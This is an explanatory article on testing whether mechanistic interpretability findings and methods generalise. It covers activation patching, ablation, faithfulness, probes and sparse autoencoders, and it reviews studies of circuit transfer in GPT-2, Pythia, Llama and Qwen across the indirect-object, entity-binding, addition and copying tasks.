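# How to test whether interpretability methods generalise across circuits and mechanisms in neural networks

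## Circuits, probes, sparse autoencoders and what it means for them to generalise

Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside a trained neural network and how they produce its behaviour. Most of the work concerns language models, and most of it examines one behaviour of one model at a time, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers look for the parts of the network responsible for that behaviour and try to identify the mechanism, meaning the internal computation that produces it. Because each result covers only one behaviour of one model, researchers need further experiments to test whether it generalises, i.e. whether it still holds when the prompts, the task or the model change.

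Published claims often go further than those experiments support. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half can be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. One recurring pattern was to state a finding from a single distribution of prompts as though it held more widely. They coded claims using verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, and they blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than bad results. Still, the gap is common enough that it helps to establish what each method measures before asking how far its results generalise.

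### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of the language models in this literature are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model keeps a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token position. Every layer adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, but each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer amounts to

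stream after = stream before + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, a matrix turns the stream at the last position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's most probable next token.

The attention output is a sum over several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each earlier position by comparing a "query" vector at the receiving position with a "key" vector at the sending one, then adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the receiving position's stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head draws from is separable from what it copies, so researchers can study each on its own. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that has been the field's standard test model, has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

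An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the original size. Roughly, attention routes and combines information, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve stored facts (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

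Attention heads, MLP blocks and single neurons are all components, meaning parts that a researcher can change separately. This is practical because the residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, so they can remove or swap one output and let the rest of the computation run as usual.

### The indirect object task and its circuit

Since every component adds to a shared stream, the output of an early component can feed into any later one. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph, with components as nodes and the possible flows of information between them as edges. A circuit is a small part of this graph that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

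The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies indirect object identification (IOI). The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the right name, here "Mary". Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A simple rule that finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains is enough to solve the task.

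Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that seem to follow this rule. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn attention away from "John". Name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. The other heads play supporting roles, and a few make the correct answer less likely. The explanation is partial even for this task, because it leaves out the MLP blocks, and the model can no longer do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed.

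### Patching, ablation and faithfulness

The basic tool for establishing that a particular head matters is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another and measures the change in output. It needs a counterfactual input, which is a minimally changed prompt with a different correct answer. For the sentence above, one such prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", where the answer is now "John". The procedure has three runs.

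In the clean run, the model processes the original sentence. In the counterfactual run, it processes the changed sentence while the researcher saves its activations. In the patched run, the model processes the original sentence again, except that one head's activation comes from the saved set. Everything downstream of that head then recomputes. The measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". With invented numbers:

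| Run | Logit for "Mary" | Logit for "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Counterfactual | 12.0 | 16.0 | −4.0 |
| Patched (one head swapped) | 14.0 | 13.0 | 1.0 |

Swapping this one head moved the logit difference by 3.0, out of the 8.0 that separate the two sentences. The researcher repeats the patched run for each head and keeps those with large effects.

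The two sentences share their grammar, their setting and the fact that a name comes next. A head that handles only these shared features has much the same activation in both runs, so swapping that activation changes little. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) presents this as the technique's main advantage. It is also the main limit, because patching traces only the difference between the two prompts. If the counterfactual sentence had three different names, the experiment would instead pick out whatever detects that a name is repeated at all. The logit difference similarly filters out components that raise both names equally, since they leave it unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that a patching result does not show how the model behaves outside the prompts used, so whether the result generalises remains an open question.

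Ablation is the broader practice of removing a component's contribution, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Mean ablation sets it to an average over many prompts. Resampling ablation sets it to the component's value on another input, which is the same as patching in a counterfactual activation. The choice matters because zero may be a value the component never takes, and later components may rely on the component's usual average as a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation, so they switched to mean ablation, averaging over sentences with three unrelated names. This average kept the information that a name was present but removed the information that one was repeated.

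A proposed circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. Barez and colleagues measure necessity as the share of performance lost. If the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and ablating the circuit reduces it to 0.6, necessity is 1 − 0.6/4.0 = 0.85.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Suppose an output requires both component A and component B. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so both are necessary, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring the behaviour back. If A or B alone is enough, restoring either brings the behaviour back, but corrupting one changes nothing because the other still produces the output. Heimersheim and Nanda use these two cases to argue for patching in both directions, from counterfactual to clean and from clean to counterfactual.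 Real models contain such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other "backup" heads began copying the name instead. A necessity test alone would have ruled out the heads that are central to the explanation. Joshi and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an average effect over many prompts does not establish that ablation would have changed the answer on any particular prompt.

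Faithfulness puts sufficiency on a scale. It is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N the full network, C the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ the "empty circuit", in which every component is ablated. Take a full model at 4.0, an empty circuit at 0 and a circuit at 3.2. Then f = (3.2 − 0)/(4.0 − 0) = 0.8, and the circuit recovers 80% of the behaviour. A score of 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 that it matches the full one.

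Assigning the empty circuit a logit difference of zero assumes that the ablation removes all information about which name is repeated. If the researcher instead fills in activations from the counterfactual sentence in the table, the empty circuit behaves like the counterfactual run and has a logit difference of −4.0. A circuit that reaches 3.2 then scores 7.2/8.0 = 0.9. This dependence on the ablation is one of several reasons to doubt that the highest-scoring circuit is the right one. Wang and colleagues used a simpler comparison with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. Their circuit fell short by 0.46, which they report as 87% of the full model's performance.

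Patching every connection one at a time is slow. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph with 80,581 edges for a model of 410 million parameters. Attribution methods quickly estimate the effect of patching each component or connection, usually from gradients. The simplest version, edge attribution patching, multiplies the difference between the clean and counterfactual activations by the gradient of the logit difference with respect to that activation. This first-order Taylor approximation treats the effect of the activation as linear, and it scores all edges at once from two forward passes and one backward pass.

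A linear estimate of a patching effect can be wrong when the gradient changes between the clean and counterfactual inputs. For example, suppose a head's activation raises the logit difference by 3 as it goes from 0 to 1 and has no further effect above 1. If its clean value is 2 and its counterfactual value is 0, real patching lowers the logit difference by 3. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is 0 × 2 = 0, and the method discards a head that matters. EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and clean inputs. Here the average gradient is 1.5, which gives the correct effect of 1.5 × 2 = 3. The result is still an estimate when the average uses few points or many components change together.

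### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Circuits describe which parts do the work. Probes and sparse autoencoders are ways of asking what information the activations carry.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. For example, to test whether a layer carries information about refusal, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, records the activation vector h for each, and fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) predicts refusal, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy on examples not used for fitting shows that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model uses the information. Joshi and colleagues give the standard alternative explanation, which is that an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. In that case,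 changing what the probe reads might have no effect on refusal.

A probe requires someone to name the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to do without this. The difficulty they address is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite an activation h as a combination of a few active features. An encoder maps h to a much longer vector z, a decoder D maps z back, and training minimises

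‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises the sum of the absolute values of z's entries, which pushes most of them to zero. Each entry of z corresponds to a candidate feature, a direction in activation space proposed to represent one meaningful variable. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the passages on which it is most active. A low loss does not rule out other explanations, because the objective does not measure whether features are meaningful and different sets of features can reach similar values of it.

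### Findings and methods

All of these tools raise two questions about generalisation that are easily confused. The first is whether a finding holds elsewhere, such as whether the 26 heads of the IOI circuit also explain the model's answers on sentences unlike the 15 templates, or whether a refusal probe still detects refusal on a new kind of request. The second is whether a method works elsewhere. For example, if patching found the right heads for IOI, will it also find the right components for addition?

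A method can generalise to a new model even when its findings do not. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model after GPT-2 small, and the same kind of search again returned a sparse set of heads that directly influence the output. Not all of these heads attended to the two names, however, so the description of name movers from GPT-2 small did not carry over unchanged. Since the search still gave a usable answer, the changed circuit alone does not show that the method failed.

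A method that does well on one set of tasks can fail on another. EAP-IG has the best average results on the MIB benchmark, but when Bayat Makou and colleagues tried it on a task of copying token sequences, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the original accuracy in models above 160 million parameters. Circuits from ACDC, a slower method that patches connections to decide which to prune, recovered 79–99%. The comparison used the circuit sizes ACDC had chosen, which may favour ACDC, but the gap is wide.

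The two questions also call for different evidence. To test a finding, researchers can hold the circuit, probe or feature fixed and measure its transfer, meaning its success on a condition other than the one it came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts transfer to held-out examples as part of strong evidence for a circuit, along with patching that restores the behaviour and ablation that destroys it. To test a method, researchers rerun the whole procedure and check whether the new result is correct, but nobody knows the correct result for an ordinary language model. They can instead use a known-mechanism model, a network built or trained so that they know in advance which computation it performs. Mueller and colleagues trained one with a known IOI circuit so that they could check directly which edges each method recovers. For models whose circuits are not known, they have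 to rely on indirect scores such as faithfulness.

### Four ranges of generality

The claim that a circuit, probe or sparse autoencoder generalises is incomplete without the range of cases it covers. The four most important ranges are new prompts for the same task, other tasks in the same model, other models, and other kinds of mechanism. Success over one range is weak evidence about the others.

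The IOI circuit has been tested on new prompts. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the original sentences. When the inserted sentence mentioned "John" a third time instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the errors were not caused simply by adding a sentence. The circuit analysis predicted the errors but not all of the model's behaviour on the new prompts. The S-inhibition heads now also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the original sentences and from the analysis of them. Wang and colleagues concede that one could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

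Comparing circuits across tasks in one model tests whether the same components do the same job in a new setting. Merullo and colleagues (2024), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues review, found that the circuits for IOI and for a task about the colours of objects share about 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 medium. This overlap suggests some generality, but components that are shared too widely may not be specific to any task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used EAP-IG to extract circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. If a set of components matters for everything the model does, finding that it matters for IOI tells us little about how the model performs IOI in particular.

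Comparing circuits across models requires deciding what counts as the same circuit. A head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect head 9 of layer 9 to do the same thing in two separately trained networks. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes comparing function, position, time of appearance in training, relations to other components, and location in weight space. Trott tested this on previous-token heads, which attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine random seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models with public training checkpoints. The heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens, in all four sizes, but their positions varied considerably more than their timing. The finding that Pythia models develop these heads early therefore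 generalised, while the specific position of a head did not. Trott measured where the heads attend, which is weaker evidence than showing by ablation what they do.

Finally, a finding might generalise to other kinds of mechanism. It would have to be fairly abstract, because a circuit for copying a word from the prompt cannot explain an answer that the model has memorised. The existence of backup components may be one such finding. Wang and colleagues found them in name copying, and McGrath and colleagues (2023) found them in factual recall, where Heimersheim and Nanda report that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

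Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether a circuit-discovery procedure returns different circuits when the underlying mechanisms differ. They trained small transformers on an artificial task with two cues. Under one cue the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and under the other it had to ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Direct ablations first confirmed, in six trained models, that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuit-discovery procedure then detected this difference, both in the connections it selected and in how the resulting circuits performed. However, these small networks were trained to keep the two rules apart, and a large language model may combine copying and recall within a single answer.

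## Testing a circuit on new prompts and variants of the same task

To test whether a circuit generalises within its task, researchers first find it on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on a held-out set of the same kind. A good score there rules out a circuit that works only for the names or numbers in the discovery prompts. They then test the unchanged circuit on variants of the task, which keep the relation between the input and the correct answer but change the wording, complexity or subject matter. An IOI variant might mention the names in the other order, add a third person, or call the people "Person X" and "Person Y".

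It is best to change one property at a time, so researchers can trace a failure to that change. The model must also be able to solve the variant, or there is no behaviour to explain.

### The IOI circuit on harder sentences

A circuit can score highly on a variant without explaining the model. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested the 26-head IOI circuit on sentences that repeat both names, for example by inserting "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. GPT-2 small's logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, but the circuit's fell only from 3.12 to 2.72, making it 1.29 times the model's. With two extra sentences about Mary, the ratio rose to 2.59.

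The circuit does too well because of how the ablation works. The original sentences had no second "Mary", so the original circuit has a path into the duplicate token heads from the second "John" but none from a second "Mary". Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore stops information about the repeated "Mary" from reaching these heads, and the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, several of these heads divide their attention about equally between the two repeated names.

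Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the new sentences. They recovered the same 26 heads, but the new circuits added 10 edges to the original 110 when "Mary" was repeated once and 20 when it was repeated twice. These larger circuits reached 77% and 78% of the model's logit difference, respectively. The heads therefore generalised, but the original set of edges did not. It is only partly clear how the heads handle two repeated names. Both the model and the circuit did better when the correct name came first, and one early head attended mostly to whichever name came first.

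Averages can hide failures even on the original sentences. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compared the circuit's full output distribution with the model's, using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. They combined 1,000 IOI prompts with 1,000 counterfactual inputs and looked at the worst of the million pairs. The mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. Many of the worst cases involved a romantic object, such as a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suggest, but did not directly test, that components outside the circuit become active in such contexts. A circuit for completing date ranges with a later year performed better, with a maximum divergence of 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases.

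The counterfactual inputs differed from the prompt in object and place as well as in names, so the ablation was harsher than the one used to find the circuit. Still, the approach can bound how bad unseen cases are likely to be. For example, with 1,282 independent samples, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 96th percentile is at least as high as the true 95th percentile. This bound applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution, and the IOI dataset had just eight objects.

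### Measuring a transfer shortfall

When a circuit scores badly on a variant, the variant may simply be hard for any circuit of that size. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deal with this by finding a second circuit on the variant itself and comparing the two. If C_i is the circuit found on variant i, and D_j the test prompts of variant j, the shortfall is

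Δ(i→j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is faithfulness. Both terms use the same test prompts and the same normalisation.

Some shortfall could arise by chance because a test set is finite. Rai and colleagues estimate how much by bootstrapping. They draw two new test sets from the existing one with replacement, compute the faithfulness of C_j on each, and record the absolute difference. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the 95th percentile of the differences as the variant's noise floor, ε_j. Transfer from i to j fails when Δ(i→j) exceeds both ε_i and ε_j.

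One of their tasks, entity binding, lists objects in lettered boxes and asks what one box contains. In variant P1 the question is about the first of eight objects, and in P8 it is about the last. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, the calculation is:

| Circuit from | Tested on | Score of target's own circuit | Score of transferred circuit | Shortfall | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
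| P1 | P8 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| P8 | P1 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

Both shortfalls exceed the floor, so neither circuit transfers.

This criterion has two weaknesses. The bootstrap varies the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed, so the floor doesn't account for how much the score would change if researchers found the circuit again on a fresh sample. The criterion also counts only shortfalls, so a circuit that greatly outperforms the model, like the IOI circuit on repeated names, would pass.

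### Results for 32 variants

Rai and colleagues built 32 variants of four tasks: 7 for IOI, 17 for entity binding, 5 for addition, and 3 for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated series of names. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the 5% of edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, and 200 prompts to test it. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They excluded a model from any variant it could not solve reliably, such as addition for GPT-2, which got every problem wrong. They compared only variants that differ in one respect, which gave 136 usable pairs.

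| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which supplies 101 of the pairs. Results varied greatly by task, and every sequence completion pair transferred both ways.

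The largest drop Rai and colleagues highlight is in entity binding on Qwen. The P1 circuit scored only 0.27 on P8, where P8's own circuit scored 0.93. In the other direction, the P8 circuit scored 1.22 on P1, higher than the 0.80 of P1's own circuit, so this pair counts as transferring one way. One-way transfer has at least two explanations. The mechanism for P8 may include everything needed for P1, or the two mechanisms may be distinct but partly overlap. Rai and colleagues therefore treat only the seven pairs that fail in both directions as their strongest evidence for different mechanisms.

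Three of the seven failures, one in each model, come from replacing names with letters in IOI. A fourth, in Llama, is between IOI sentences with three people and sentences with added filler text. The other three are entity-binding pairs that involve the last position. Some failures are slight. On Qwen, the P8 circuit scored 0.92 on P4, while P4's own circuit scored 0.98. That shortfall of 0.059 is just above the floor of 0.053.

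Rai and colleagues also measured how many edges the circuits share, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either. The median was 0.45 for pairs in which neither circuit transferred to the other's task, 0.55 for pairs in which only one did, and 0.54 for pairs in which both did. Overlap therefore gives little indication of whether a pair transfers in one direction or both. The circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three had a similarity of only 0.36, yet each scored as well on the other task's test prompts as the circuit found for that task.

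### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

A dataset may contain prompts that the model handles in different ways. Attribution methods usually average each edge's score over all prompts, so the final circuit can include edges from several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing two tasks in equal parts and finding one circuit for the mixture.

For addition and entity binding in Llama, each task's dedicated circuit was nearly useless on the other task. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, worse than the fully ablated model, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit, with the same number of edges, scored 0.92 on addition, equal to the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. It looks like the two dedicated circuits joined together, since 28% of its edges were in both, 15%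 only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

Averaging does not always produce such a mixture. When simple edge attribution patching replaced EAP-IG, the pattern appeared in seven of nine task pairs. One exception was addition and entity binding in Llama, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. Even so, the experiment shows that a high faithfulness score on a dataset does not prove that the model uses a single mechanism for it.

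As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose data-driven circuit discovery, which groups the prompts before searching for circuits. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total attribution.
3. Compress these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt and cluster prompts with similar patterns.
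4. Run the usual circuit search on each cluster.

When prompts from different tasks were mixed, every cluster contained prompts from only one task. Clustering also largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth pair showed the same pattern more weakly. Random groups of prompts produced a visible boundary in two of the seven. For pairs whose circuits had transferred in one or both directions, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping.

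Clustering works best where the differences are already large. Within a task, Rai and colleagues also had to set the number of clusters to the known number of variants, because the automatic criterion split the data too finely. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about mechanisms that still need testing.

Another approach is to find a separate circuit for each prompt. Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use ACC++, which traces why each attention head attends where it does from a single run of the model, without patching. Their IOI circuits cluster clearly into prompt families based on sentence structure. The same heads can receive systematically different signals in different families, corresponding to different ways of identifying the right name. Across languages, the model reused components for IOI, but the signals were often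 specific to a language. Finding the same 26 heads on a new kind of sentence therefore does not guarantee that the heads are doing the same thing.

### When different circuits share one mechanism

It is tempting to read differences between circuits as differences in how the model solves a task. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, makes a version of this inference. Instead of choosing which edges belong to a circuit, Sun gives each edge e a score

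c(e) = average of [L(model without e) − L(full model)]

where L is a performance measure. Two such "soft circuits" are similar if they rank the edges in a similar order. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average rank correlation between subtasks stays above a chosen threshold, however one divides the task among the divisions considered.

Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of one to eight digits in the two numbers. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits for these subtasks formed roughly five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into different families from those with a longer second number. Swapping the two lengths also changed accuracy, in some cases by more than 20%, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum.

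This association is useful, but it does not establish that the model adds the two kinds of problem by different methods. The number of families depends on the threshold, with a single family at 0.4 and almost as many families as subtasks near 1. The addition study also used one soft circuit per subtask, so it does not measure how similar two circuits from the same subtask would be. Sun acknowledges that different circuits may carry out the same algorithm.

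Bayat Makou and colleagues tested that possibility. In their main task, the model sees a series of unrelated words, then the first five words again, and must predict the word that originally followed them. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, with four frequency bands and a control condition that used a natural mixture. The copying rule is the same for rare and common words. They ran ACDC on three separate samples of prompts per condition for each of five Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

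Circuits from different bands differed, but circuits from different samples of the same band differed almost as much. In the largest model, the average Jaccard similarity was 0.366 between bands and 0.385 within a band, and just 21–27% of edges appeared in all three samples of the same band. Across the models, within-band and between-band similarity differed by 0.013 to 0.032, which is statistically reliable but small compared with the variation from one search to the next.

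The circuits were also almost as accurate on the other bands as on their own, with an average difference of only two or three percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits appear specialised without reliable evidence that the model computes the answer differently across bands.

A shared core performs much of the common computation. The edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding edges present in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in the four larger models. The core contained a high proportion of the known copying heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to the word that followed it.

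Bayat Makou and colleagues compared how much the edges outside the core helped on their own band and on other bands. In the largest model, adding one band's edges to the core raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 elsewhere, a ratio of 97%. The ratio was at least 81% in every model. The researchers describe the added edges as unique to one band, but the gains match the entire gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models. This suggests that some of the added edges were shared with other bands, so the scores of full circuits are safer evidence.

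In another test, which did not use the discovered circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position of one prompt with that of a second prompt from another frequency band. In the four larger models, the output switched to the second prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did at most 0.1 percentage points better. The researchers also repeated the main transfer analysis on subject–verb agreement, where the model must choose between "is" and "are", and circuits again transferred broadly across frequency bands.

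Not every individual transfer was good. In the largest model, circuits for rare words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, but circuits for common words reached only 71.7% on rare ones. Such an asymmetry could count as one-way transfer under Rai and colleagues' criterion. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to circuit size, because ACDC kept more edges for rare words. In subject–verb agreement, where circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Differences in circuit size cannot explain the one-way transfers that Rai and colleagues found, because all of their circuits contain 5% of the edges.

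### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

The researcher's choice of what to leave intact during a test also affects whether a circuit appears to transfer. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. In edge-level evaluation, B receives A's normal output, while C and D receive A's output from a counterfactual input. In source-level evaluation, B, C and D all receive A's normal output because A is in the circuit, so the test includes the edges from A to C and from A to D, which the circuit was supposed to leave out.

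Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the shared core. Its accuracy under edge-level evaluation ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across models. Source-level evaluation raised it by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest. Source-level evaluation can therefore make an incomplete circuit look almost complete. It could also make circuits for two different mechanisms look interchangeable, because the extra edges may supply what a circuit lacks. The 85-point increase was measured on a deliberately incomplete core, so published circuit scores are not necessarily inflated by that much.

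### Separating different mechanisms from different samples

The two main studies varied different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the rule and sentence structure fixed and changed the frequency of the words. Rai and colleagues changed the number of people, the position of the queried object and the kind of label, any of which might require the model to find the answer differently. On sequence completion, which is close to Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, all nine of Rai and colleagues' pairs transferred in both directions. Models may therefore use one mechanism for copying and several for entity binding, and circuits can differ in either case.

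To tell these cases apart, researchers need several circuits for each condition, found on separate samples of prompts. They can then compare, at edge level, how well a circuit works on a new sample of its own condition with how well it works on the other condition. If it works well on both, the circuits probably reflect different samples of one mechanism, even if they share few edges. If circuits transfer between samples of the same condition but circuits from each condition fail on the other, different mechanisms become more likely. Researchers can then directly ablate the components specific to one condition to check whether they are necessary there and unnecessary in the other.

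Bayat Makou and colleagues got a clear positive result with six small models trained to switch between copying and using a memorised table. Removing the attention heads in the layers after the first impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers did the reverse. Circuits transferred almost perfectly between samples of the same rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with an average transfer ratio of −0.06, compared with at least 0.81 for the frequency bands.

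| Comparison | Edge similarity, same condition | Edge similarity, different conditions | Result on the other condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 0.39 | 0.37 | Accuracy 0.86, against 0.88 on own band |
| Two known rules (Bayat Makou and colleagues) | 0.79 | 0.21 | Accuracy 0.58, against 1.00 on own rule |
| Seven pairs that fail both ways (Rai and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.30–0.48 | Faithfulness 0.06–0.54 below the target's own circuit |

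The transfer test could still miss a small difference between frequency bands. The smallest own-band advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. Bayat Makou and colleagues found advantages of 1.6 to 2.9 points when they added the non-core edges. These disappeared under zero ablation, but this ablation also reduced models with 410 million or more parameters to near-chance accuracy, leaving little to measure. Under mean ablation the advantage was not statistically significant, although the transfer ratio in the largest model fell to 66%.

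Their circuits also treat an edge as either present or absent across the whole prompt. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, transferring the circuit would preserve both uses, so the test would not detect the difference. The edges also would not show whether the same heads carry different signals, as Franco and Rohr found they do in IOI.

The seven two-way failures reported by Rai and colleagues meet part of the stronger standard. The two circuits in each pair share fewer edges than circuits found on separate halves of the same variant, and each fails on the other's variant. But Rai and colleagues don't measure how much faithfulness changes between repeated searches, and the GPT-2 results suggest that this could matter. On IOI prompts with both name orders, the circuit found on those prompts scored 0.73, but a circuit found on only one order scored 0.85. That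 difference of 0.12 is nearly as large as the 0.127 shortfall that counted as a failure for the letter-label circuit on the same prompts. A change in the discovery sample could plausibly explain some of the smaller failures, but is less likely to explain the largest, such as the 0.54 shortfall between positions P3 and P8 on Qwen.

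## Testing whether a circuit is specific to its task

When the circuits for two tasks share many components, the model may be using one algorithm for both, or nearly every task may need those components. For example, an early MLP block that converts tokens into a usable form could appear in the circuits for addition, grammar and trivia.

A shared answer format can also produce overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that attention heads selected on symbolic prompts were partly reused on natural-language prompts. The heads might combine evidence in the same way in both tasks, but both tasks required a yes-or-no answer, so the heads might only help produce that answer. Researchers separate such possibilities by measuring specificity, which is how much more ablating a task's circuit harms that task than other tasks.

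### Earlier evidence for shared circuits

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared the circuits for IOI and Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium. A Colored Objects prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil. The study used path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates the direct effect of one component on another. Of the 32 heads in either circuit, 25 (78%) were in both. In both tasks, early heads detect a repeated word and late mover heads copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in the heads between these stages. IOI uses inhibition heads to turn the mover heads away from the wrong name, while Colored Objects uses heads that signal to the mover heads which object the question is about.

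GPT-2 medium always output one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, and its inhibition heads spread their attention over all three. Merullo and colleagues then made three inhibition heads attend only to the two wrong colours, and did the same with one "negative mover" head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%. The intervention requires knowing which colours are wrong, so the improvement alone is not very surprising. But the mover heads, whose attention the researchers had not set, also attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the logits, which is better evidence. Inhibition and mover heads interact the same way in IOI, so the two tasks appear to share this interaction as well as the heads themselves.

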